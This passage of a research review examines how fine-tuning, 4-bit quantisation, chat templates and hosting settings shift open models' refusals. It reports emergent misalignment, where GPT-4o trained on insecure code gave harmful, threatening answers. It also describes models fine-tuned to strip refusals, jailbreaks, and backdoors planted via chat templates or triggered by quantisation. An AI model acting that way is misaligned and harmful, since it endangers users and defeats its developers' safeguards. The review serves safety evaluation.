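The size of the rise depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B trained for four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, so randomness in sampling contributed to the gap as well as randomness in training. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned snapshot also varied more than repeated tests of the original model. One snapshot scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

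The further experiment was meant to find the cause of the damage. The researchers kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but trained Llama-3.2-1B on answers it had written itself. The model's harmfulness ended only slightly above its starting level, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was below that level. The procedure was otherwise the same, so most of the damage must come from new content or a new format in the training data.

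The starting models may not have been instruction-tuned. The paper says they were, but it links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on their instruction-tuned versions. If the researchers used the linked models, the "before" score comes from models that had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Part of the rise in harmfulness could then come from the models learning to answer questions at all, and a model would learn little about that from training on its own answers. The comparison between seeds is valid either way, because it is between fine-tuned models.

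### When the measurement misleads

The same group at Canada's National Research Council avoided this ambiguity in a second study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They started with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained each on five harmless datasets with several LoRA settings, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

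Training on school mathematics raised the share of harmful replies from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8% to 7.0% in Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-4B. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore improve a model with weak safety behaviour, at least on this measure.

Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, led to much higher measured rates of harmful replies, 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had learned the answer format too well and often answered a harmful question with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe. But replying "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions gives away nothing dangerous, so these classifications reflected a lost ability to write sensible answers rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend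 always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to another language model, beside the safety score.

Some of the average rise in attack success in *SafeGene* could be the same misreading. Its four training tasks were sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. All of them have short, fixed answers, and an automated judge scored the replies to harmful prompts. The largest jumps on BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks, included Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 34.0% to 61.5% after sentiment training. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 40.7% to 35.6% after yes-or-no training.

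Even when replies are coherent, the conclusion can depend on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance rather than harm. Between the first and fifth epochs of training Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, Llama Guard recorded fewer harmful replies while the SORRY-Bench judge recorded more compliance. Both can be right, because a reply can comply with a request without being harmful. In the earlier study by Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a relative. A fine-tuned Llama answered with a harmless remark about the economy and a fine-tuned Mistral produced a stream of abuse, but that study's judge counted both as fulfilling the request.

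The choice of benchmark can also reverse a result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies much less often than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more often on a set of prompts with unmistakably harmful intent. An uploader could choose to report only the SORRY-Bench result and truthfully say that fine-tuning had improved safety.

### Fine-tunes that people publish

Researchers choose clean datasets and ordinary settings, while the models on Hugging Face come from people with many different aims. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi compared public derivatives with the instruction-tuned models of the same lineage on five benchmarks of harmful requests, scoring safety from 0 to 100. Seven derivatives in the Llama-3.2-1B lineage ranged from 14.2 points less safe to 6.2 points safer, with an average loss of 3.1 points. The paper's average loss is 4.9 points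 because it also includes the version of Llama-3.2-1B without instruction tuning, which scored 17.5 points below the instruction-tuned one. That gap gives some idea of how much the choice of starting model could matter in the study by Fraser and colleagues.

Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B ranged from 13.5 points less safe to 18.5 points safer, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The 18.5-point gain probably isn't an improvement, because the same derivative scored 29.7 points worse on harmless prompts that a model should answer. It had been trained to call software functions and seems to have become much more likely to refuse in general. Seth and colleagues avoid mistaking this for safety by having their testing software report refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts separately.

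A derivative's label predicted little about how much its safety had changed. One Llama derivative was named "Abliterated", the usual term for a model whose refusals have been deliberately removed, yet it was only 1.9 points less safe than the instruction-tuned model. A Qwen derivative for writing code lost 13.5 points.

Han and Takahashi favoured models with detailed documentation, and they acknowledge that their sample is not random. They would have been less likely to select the company's copy, because its card does not describe the fine-tuning data. Models like it could be better or worse than the ones they tested.

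Some evidence from larger models comes from medical fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests safety in Japanese medical conversations, and two public medical fine-tunes scored lower than the general models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the Qwen3-8B fine-tune and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the Qwen3-32B fine-tune, a larger drop. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six of its measures. These covered clinical reliability and fairness, including how well the model handled contradictory information, so a refusal test would not have detected the decline.

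*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a broader comparison, found no such pattern across 14 medical models paired with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates, and the average difference of 3.4 points in favour of the medical models was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models, which derive from Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Someone who knows only that a model had "medical fine-tuning" therefore cannot predict whether it became safer or less safe.

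Fine-tuning meant to improve safety can also weaken it, so a record of its purpose is not much better than no record. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) succeeded more often after models were fine-tuned to resist them in several languages. This happened with both LoRA and training of all the weights, and not only in models below 10 billion parameters.

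### Does the training method matter?

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with three other methods that fine-tune a model with little compute: IA³, prompt-tuning and P-tuning. It tested them on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. IA³ learns factors that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and learn artificial tokens to place before the user's input.

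Across 235 fine-tuned models, the average safety score on 330 harmful prompts fell by 2.6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The fine-tuning methods LoRA and IA³ mostly preserved safety or improved it slightly, while the two prompt-based methods reduced it more often and gave less predictable results. The standard deviation of the safety change was 3.1 points for IA³ and 10.9 for P-tuning, one of the prompt-based methods.

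The effect also depended on the parent model. Only Gemma declined significantly on average. Mistral, whose developer describes no safety training, varied the most. It was also the least safe before fine-tuning, scoring 55 against Llama's 94.

Taraghi and colleagues found that about 96% of nearly 50,000 adapters on Hugging Face used LoRA, so an unknown adapter was probably made with one of the less disruptive methods. Their results may be a little optimistic, though, because they removed 29 of their 264 fine-tuned models for crashing or losing most of their ability to hold a conversation. A company that downloads a stranger's model would have to test for these problems itself.

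### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that results from training on a narrow task and extends well beyond it.

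How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that its researchers had picked for interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person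 with a gun.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misalignment rising by 13.4 percentage points on this test and 23.1 on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds tested. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed it with only one. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. Size does not fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 but showed the effect less consistently.

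A company would probably be wrong to assume that a small model is immune, because the rate of two in twelve applies to insecure code. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four main models became misaligned after training on each of three other narrow datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports). Even the models whose pretraining had given them the lowest initial rates of misalignment were susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves cite work in which medical and security data had a stronger effect than code.

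Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to make such results comparable. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, dangerous content and flattery of the user, on 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a user can infer little from that rate about which behaviours to expect.

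Controls trained on the same prompts with good answers, available for 12 of the 13 datasets, showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can leave safety intact. However, the fine-tunes used a low learning rate, a single epoch and only one seed each. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives reason to worry about the single seed, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

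Emergent misalignment is a particular problem for the company because all 400 of the parent developer's prompts were harmful requests. A model that still refuses such requests could give dangerous advice in response to innocent questions, and the company would find this out only by also testing it with innocent questions.

### Which missing records matter most

**Training data.** The actual examples are the most useful record. Fraser and colleagues removed most of the harm by changing only the answers. A dataset's name is much less informative, because some parts of a harmless dataset do more damage than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorted Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and trained Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success fell steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats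 did the most damage. Format also affects whether the test can be trusted, as the models that answered in single letters show.

An evaluator needs the parent model's exact version and its safety score before fine-tuning. Taraghi and colleagues applied the same methods to four parents and got different average changes, and Qwen3-4B had room to improve because its starting score was so poor. Knowing the parent also helps with repairs. Some of the quickest methods in the library by Seth and colleagues patch a damaged model using the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base, so they require both models.

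The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found an attack success rate of only 13.9% at the lowest rate it tested, even with the riskiest Dolly subset. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. Taraghi and colleagues found little difference between a low rate and one 50 times higher, but their comparison excluded models that crashed, many of which had trained at the high rate.

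The stopping point can matter just as much. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet measurably misaligned. Accurate training records for that snapshot and the final one could be almost identical.

Model cards often list the **number of epochs**, but it is a poor predictor of safety changes by itself. Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one epoch and five. Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or stay level, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw it rise over the first two epochs and then fall. The three groups used different models, judges and settings, any of which could explain the disagreement.

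The adapter method and the type of training mainly affect how widely results vary. Taraghi and colleagues compared supervised training on example answers with DPO, a form of preference training. The average safety changes were less than 2 points apart, but the standard deviation was 9.9 points for supervised training and 3.5 for DPO.

A complete record should include the random seed because it helps others repeat the training, but nobody can predict from the seed whether a run will turn out well. In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues observed, an evaluator who knew everything about the Dolly recipe except the seed could have been wrong by 9 points. Good records narrow the range of likely effects, but only testing the released files can show where a particular model falls in that range.

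### A reference class of measured shifts

When records are missing, an evaluator can start from how comparable fine-tunes have changed safety behaviour. The table gives these changes in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale. A plus sign means the model became less safe. The table leaves out Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for multiple-choice and yes-or-no training because incoherent replies make those scores unreliable.

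| Fine-tuning | Models and unsafe rate before | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics; science | Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1% | +1.8; −1.5 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Mathematics; science | Qwen3-8B, 6.8% | +0.2; −1.1 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Mathematics; science | Llama-3.2-1B, 9.4% | +1.8; +1.4 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Mathematics; science | Qwen3-4B, 27.0% | −18.6; −12.9 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
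| Four tasks with short, fixed answers | Five models, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, average 32.2% | Average +7.7; from −5.1 to +27.5 on BeaverTails | *SafeGene* |
| General conversation, four adapter methods | 235 fine-tunes of four models, 7 to 8 billion parameters, 6% to 45% | Average +2.6 | Taraghi and colleagues |
| Public derivatives, various purposes | Seven from the Llama-3.2-1B lineage | Average +3.1; from −6.2 to +14.2 | *Safety Direction Adapter* |
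| Public derivatives, various purposes | Four from Qwen3-1.7B | Average −0.7; from −18.5 to +13.5 | *Safety Direction Adapter* |
| Public medical models | 14 pairs, various sizes | Average −3.4 | *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | +13.4 (misaligned completions) | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Harmful examples, to remove refusals | Llama 2-Chat, 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral-Instruct, 0% | About +99 | Lermen and Rogers-Smith, as reported by Fraser and colleagues |

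Averaging the last two columns would not give a reliable expected change, because the rows use different prompts and judges. The possible improvement also depends on the starting rate. A parent with a 27% rate of harmful replies can improve by 20 points, but the company's parent started at 1% and can improve by 1 point at most. It has far more room to get worse, so the large improvements in the table should not reassure the company. The closest rows are probably those for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which also started with low rates and moved by less than 2 points. On the same scale, a 2-point rise would triple the company's rate.

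Those two rows describe good-faith training on ordinary school subjects, but the company does not know whether its model was trained that way. If the stranger instead set out to disable the parent model's safeguards, the last row of the table applies.

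## How much can compression, packaging and storage change safety behaviour?

After the fine-tuning, somebody compressed the company's copy to 4 bits, and this step also went unrecorded. Ferrara (2026), in *The model you audit is not the model you ship*, observes that developers evaluate a model at full precision, and that people then apply the results to the compressed version and rarely check it again. Whether this does harm depends on the build, meaning one compressed version of one model. In experiments, some 4-bit builds refused about as often as the original, some lost most of their refusals, and a few refused more.

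### Rounding weights to sixteen values

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit build allows only 16 different values within each small group of weights. Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.137 rounds to 0.15, an error of +0.013, and a weight of −0.082 rounds to −0.10, an error of −0.018. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.003 apart, and 0.137 becomes roughly 0.138.

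The file then stores a number from 0 to 15 for each weight, plus a starting value and a spacing for each group. If those two extra numbers take 16 bits each and a group has 64 weights, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file averages 4.5 bits per weight. An unusually large weight widens the spacing for every other weight in its group, so smaller groups reduce the damage but take more space.

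The most common names attached to quantised models are GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is a file format, used by llama.cpp and other programs, that can hold weights at several levels of precision. These levels have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, where the first digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The average is often higher, and Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* puts Q4_K_M at about 4.85 bits. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5% of quantised model distributions on Hugging Face in April 2026.

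AWQ and GPTQ both choose the rounded values by first running sample text through the model. AWQ uses the text to find the weights that most affect the model's internal signals, then rescales them so that rounding affects them less. GPTQ works layer by layer, and after rounding some weights it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. Because the sample text affects the result, a complete record of an AWQ or GPTQ build has to include that text.

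### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Checking that a compressed model still writes well takes little effort, and developers may skip the safety tests if it does. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters, according to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), a self-published report on the same combinations. Six of the 51 are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed builds: 34 in GGUF, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Each build received up to 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety.

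Kadadekar looked for builds in which refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Nine builds met this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. In these, refusals fell by 62 points for Llama-3.2-1B with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, by 55 for Phi-2 with GPTQ, and by 12 to 23 for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The other two were low-precision GGUF builds, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K. No Q5_K_M build met the definition. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals with AWQ and GPTQ, so a quality check would have caught those failures.

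After Llama-3.2-1B's weights were rounded, its BERTScore, a measure of quality, rose by more than 8 points while its refusals collapsed. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much. BERTScore measures how closely a reply matches a reference answer, and it is probably a rough guide even to quality. Kadadekar also compared quality measures with safety measures in 36 pairings. In every pairing, the two tended to move together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no quality score could serve as a general warning of changes in safety.

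The size of the largest losses depends somewhat on how refusals are counted. The 68-point fall comes from the study's direct count, while the largest change on a language-model judge's count was 57 points. For one Mistral-7B build, the refusal rate from phrase matching differed from the judge's by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. The relabelling did not change the status of any of the nine builds on the list, or of a tenth that had narrowly missed the definition. No human checked the labels. However, the Q8_0 builds in the same study moved by at most 2.6 points on the judge's count, so losses of 20 points or more are hard to explain as noise.

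Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal signals. Checking that direction did not help to identify the bad builds, because it was nearly the same as in the original in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The wording of the replies was more informative, since the affected builds opened their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar turned this into a screening score that flagged all ten builds of concern, but set its weights and cut-off using the same 45 builds, so it may do less well on others.

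### Matched perturbations

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether refusals change because of the specific errors that rounding introduces, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

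The study used three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya made most of the builds with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, and tested them in two ways. In the "forced start", the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued it. In the "free start", the model received a jailbreak prompt and began its own reply.

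- **Qwen2.5-3B** continued into harmful content more often after a forced start. According to the judge model, the rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% of 562 requests. Kaya's own blind labels put the rise at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. With a free start there was no significant change.
- **Llama-3.2-3B** did not change with a forced start. With a free start, it complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding.
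- **Qwen3-4B** showed no significant shift in either test.

The 4-bit Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

These shifts are averages over many prompts, and replies to individual prompts are much less stable. When Kaya compared the 4-bit Llama with the original under a forced start, the judge's label changed for 104 of the 562 requests, but the overall rate stayed the same because the changes in each direction cancelled out. Counting only the changed labels would suggest that compression had altered nearly a fifth of the model's behaviour.

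Kaya's 8-bit builds show how much replies can change even when compression barely alters a model. The builds assigned nearly the same probabilities to reference text as the originals did, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their forced-start replies matched the originals token for token, and the judge's label changed for between 3% and 10% of requests. The likely cause is near-ties between tokens, which the monitoring method B3IT exploits, since one switched token can change the rest of the reply. The rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any of the three models, and every interval included zero.

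The 8-bit build therefore works as a null comparison because it changes little of importance. An evaluator should check whether the 4-bit build shifts the rate by more than the 8-bit build does. Otherwise, ordinary variation in the replies could be mistaken for an effect of compression.

Kaya built models with artificial errors to separate the effect of the rounding error's pattern from the effect of its size. In the earlier example, rounding changed one weight by +0.013 and another by −0.018. A "mirror" build reverses the signs, changing them by −0.013 and +0.018. A shuffled build keeps the errors but moves them to different weights in the group, so the first weight might change by −0.018 and the second by +0.013. Another build replaces the errors with random noise of the same overall size. Kaya also built models with half and twice the real error.

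| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror of the real error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six builds | +0.4 (from −2.5 to +2.7) | −1.1 (from −7.3 to +6.5) |
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The figures are changes in the rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points. Shuffled and random errors of the same size moved the rate in both directions, with an average change close to zero, so the size of the disturbance alone does not seem to explain why Llama refused more. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, although neither mirror result was statistically significant by itself. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on which weights rounding raised and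 which it lowered.

The evidence for this is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled builds all complied less often than the original, by 4.8 points on average, which is almost half the real shift. Six artificial builds per model are also too few to show the full range of effects that errors of that size can have.

The size of the error still matters when its pattern is fixed, since doubling it nearly doubled the shift in both models. But error size is a poor way to compare different builds. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, introduced larger errors into Qwen2.5-3B than the default method did, yet the forced-start rate fell by only 0.7 points. At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text had hardly changed, so that build would probably have passed a perplexity check.

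### Where the studies agree and differ

Both studies found little change at 8 bits and in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format. At Q4_K_M, Kadadekar measured changes of at most 2.7 points across six models on the judge's count, and Kaya measured changes of −1.2 and +2.5 points in two models. In both studies, neither text quality nor the refusal direction identified the builds whose safety behaviour had changed. In Kaya's experiments, the real rounding error moved the internal signals along the refusal direction as predicted, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged.

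The studies disagree most about AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's builds of Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. The two studies used different harmful prompts. They also made the builds with different software, so the rounding errors probably differed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others, so the comparison between formats is partly a comparison between programs. Kaya found no significant difference between mlx-lm and llama.cpp when both ran at full precision and received the same tokens.

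Most other measurements are closer to Kaya's. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on 313 forbidden requests, using 8-bit and 4-bit builds from a third family of software. The share of harmful replies changed by at most 2.9 percentage points, and no 4-bit build had a higher share than its original. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of unsafe replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 16.0% to 17.5% with AWQ and to 19.2% with GPTQ. The standard deviation between repeated runs of the original was 3.3 percentage points, so neither rise is clearly more than chance. Gemma-7B's share fell slightly with both methods.

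The results also depend on the kind of safety test. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested builds of Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark. At 4 bits without AWQ, the model fulfilled 19.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 14.7%, and complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. The 8-bit build's deception rate also rose, by 4.3 points, so part of the 4-bit build's 11-point rise may mean little. With AWQ, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

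A model damaged by compression can look like a dangerous one. In the same study, the rate at which a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, fulfilled requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits. But Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the 4-bit replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% before compression. When asked for an insult, the model repeated a muddled sentence about insinuation. An automated judge may have counted some nonsense as compliance, as with the fine-tuned models that answered in single letters.

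Rounding errors follow some general rules. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* that, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to make large errors on the same inputs, with a correlation of 0.82. These are errors in predicting text, and Kaya's results suggest that the same regularity does not extend to whether refusals increase or decrease.

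Compression can also mean pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. According to *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), removing 20% of the weights reduced Gemma-2-2B's safety behaviour by at most 2%, while other small models lost much more.

### A reference class for compressed builds

The next table lists these results in percentage points. A plus sign means less safe behaviour, and "either way" means the source gives the size of the largest change but not its direction.

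| Format | Models | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit GGUF (Q8_0) | Four, 1.2 to 3.2 billion parameters | Up to 2.6 either way | Kadadekar |
| Other 8-bit | Three, 3 to 4 billion | −1.2 to +0.7, forced start | Kaya |
| Other 8-bit | Six, 1.7 to 9 billion | −1.9 to +2.9 | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| GGUF Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M | Six, 1.2 to 7.6 billion | Up to 2.7 either way | Kadadekar |
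| GGUF Q4_K_M | Qwen2.5-3B; Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2; +2.5 | Kaya |
| GGUF Q3_K_S; Q2_K | Six, 1.2 to 7.6 billion | Up to 8.2; up to 16.4 either way | Kadadekar |
| mlx-lm default 4-bit | Three, 3 to 4 billion | −1.6 to +6.2, forced start; −10.3 to +3.8, free start | Kaya |
| Other 4-bit (NF4) | Six, 1.7 to 9 billion | −2.9 to 0.0 | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Other 4-bit (INT4) | Qwen3-4B | +4.3 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
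| AWQ; GPTQ | Five; six, 1.2 to 7.6 billion | Up to 56.8; up to 51.4 either way | Kadadekar |
| AWQ | Qwen2.5-3B; Llama-3.2-3B | +4.8; +1.0 | Kaya |
| GPTQ | Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 | Kaya |
| AWQ; GPTQ | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5; +3.2 | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* |

The company can usually tell from the files which format it has. If its copy is a Q4_K_M build, the eight closest results in the table are all below 3 points. That is some reassurance, but Kadadekar's full set of checks rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, and even a rise of nearly 3 points would be large compared with the parent's 1%. If the copy uses AWQ or GPTQ, the results range from a small improvement to a loss of more than 50 points, so the company learns very little from the label. None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the table is weak evidence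 about larger ones.

The company also can't add a figure from this table to one for fine-tuning, because rounding can erase small changes to the weights. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.137 to 0.141, both values would round to 0.15 in the earlier example. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest a similar effect in a version of Qwen3-4B from which somebody had removed the refusals. Its share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5% at 4 bits, but this is a difference of only nine replies and could be chance.

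### Templates, tokenizers and settings

Converting a model also repackages it. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer settings, the model's dimensions and usually the chat template, so a converted model can differ from the original in any of these. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face.

A mismatched template can weaken refusals. Fogel and colleagues cite ChatBug, a study in which departing from the conversation format used in training led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. This may happen because a model learned to refuse in conversations with particular markers, and input without those markers looks less like its training examples.

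Even the correct template can change what a model receives. Most templates are small programs that run each time someone sends a message. Kaya notes that the Llama-3.2-3B template inserts the current date and the Qwen2.5-3B template adds a default system prompt. An evaluator who repeats a Llama test a month later with the same files and questions therefore sends slightly different input. Kaya set a fixed date to keep the builds comparable, but did not measure how much the date matters. Attackers can also plant harmful behaviour through a template, or prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation.

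A tokenizer mismatch can do similar damage. If the packaged tokenizer assigns different token numbers than the model was trained on, or splits a special marker into ordinary word fragments, the model no longer receives the format it learned. Severe mismatches produce gibberish and are easy to spot. A missing end-of-turn marker could leave the text fluent while affecting refusals in the way ChatBug describes, but that is an inference from how the files work, not a measured result.

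Rounding a model's weights can cause formatting faults that most people would blame on packaging, such as a wrong stop setting in the configuration. In Kaya's tests, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop at the end of 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and went on to write the user's next message. The fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies after Kaya converted the rounded weights back into an ordinary 16-bit model, so rounding had caused it.

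### The same weights on different hosts

Hosts add their own settings when they serve an open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 29 providers in the last quarter of 2025, including 23 that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices for the same model tended to be close to the official ones, while speed, maximum conversation length and error handling varied much more. The study did not measure safety, but a host that truncates long conversations could remove safety instructions near the beginning.

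Compressing a model's key-value cache can reduce its refusals. Serving software uses this cache to store intermediate results for earlier tokens while the model writes, and compressing it lets a host serve more users at once. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested cache compression on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at a setting that raised perplexity by only 3%. With a standard 8-bit cache format in the serving program vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B had a "conditional flip" rate of 30.3%, apparently the share of its original refusals that changed. The precision at which refusals began to fail differed between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them.

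The weights do not change in these experiments, so a host could serve exactly the files that the evaluators tested, with matching hashes, and still get fewer refusals. This also complicates the advice to use 8 bits where possible, because Kaya's results support 8-bit weights in three small models but do not cover an 8-bit cache.

Hosts can also make it impossible to repeat a test exactly. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found one provider that rejects a temperature of zero and accepts only 0.6. An evaluator who first ran a test at zero would have to rerun it there at 0.6, which makes the replies more random.

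Resellers may serve different weights from those of the model they advertise. In an audit of eleven reseller platforms, *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models in the audit. Like the earlier audits, this one did not test how safely the flagged endpoints behave.

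### Damaged files and re-uploads

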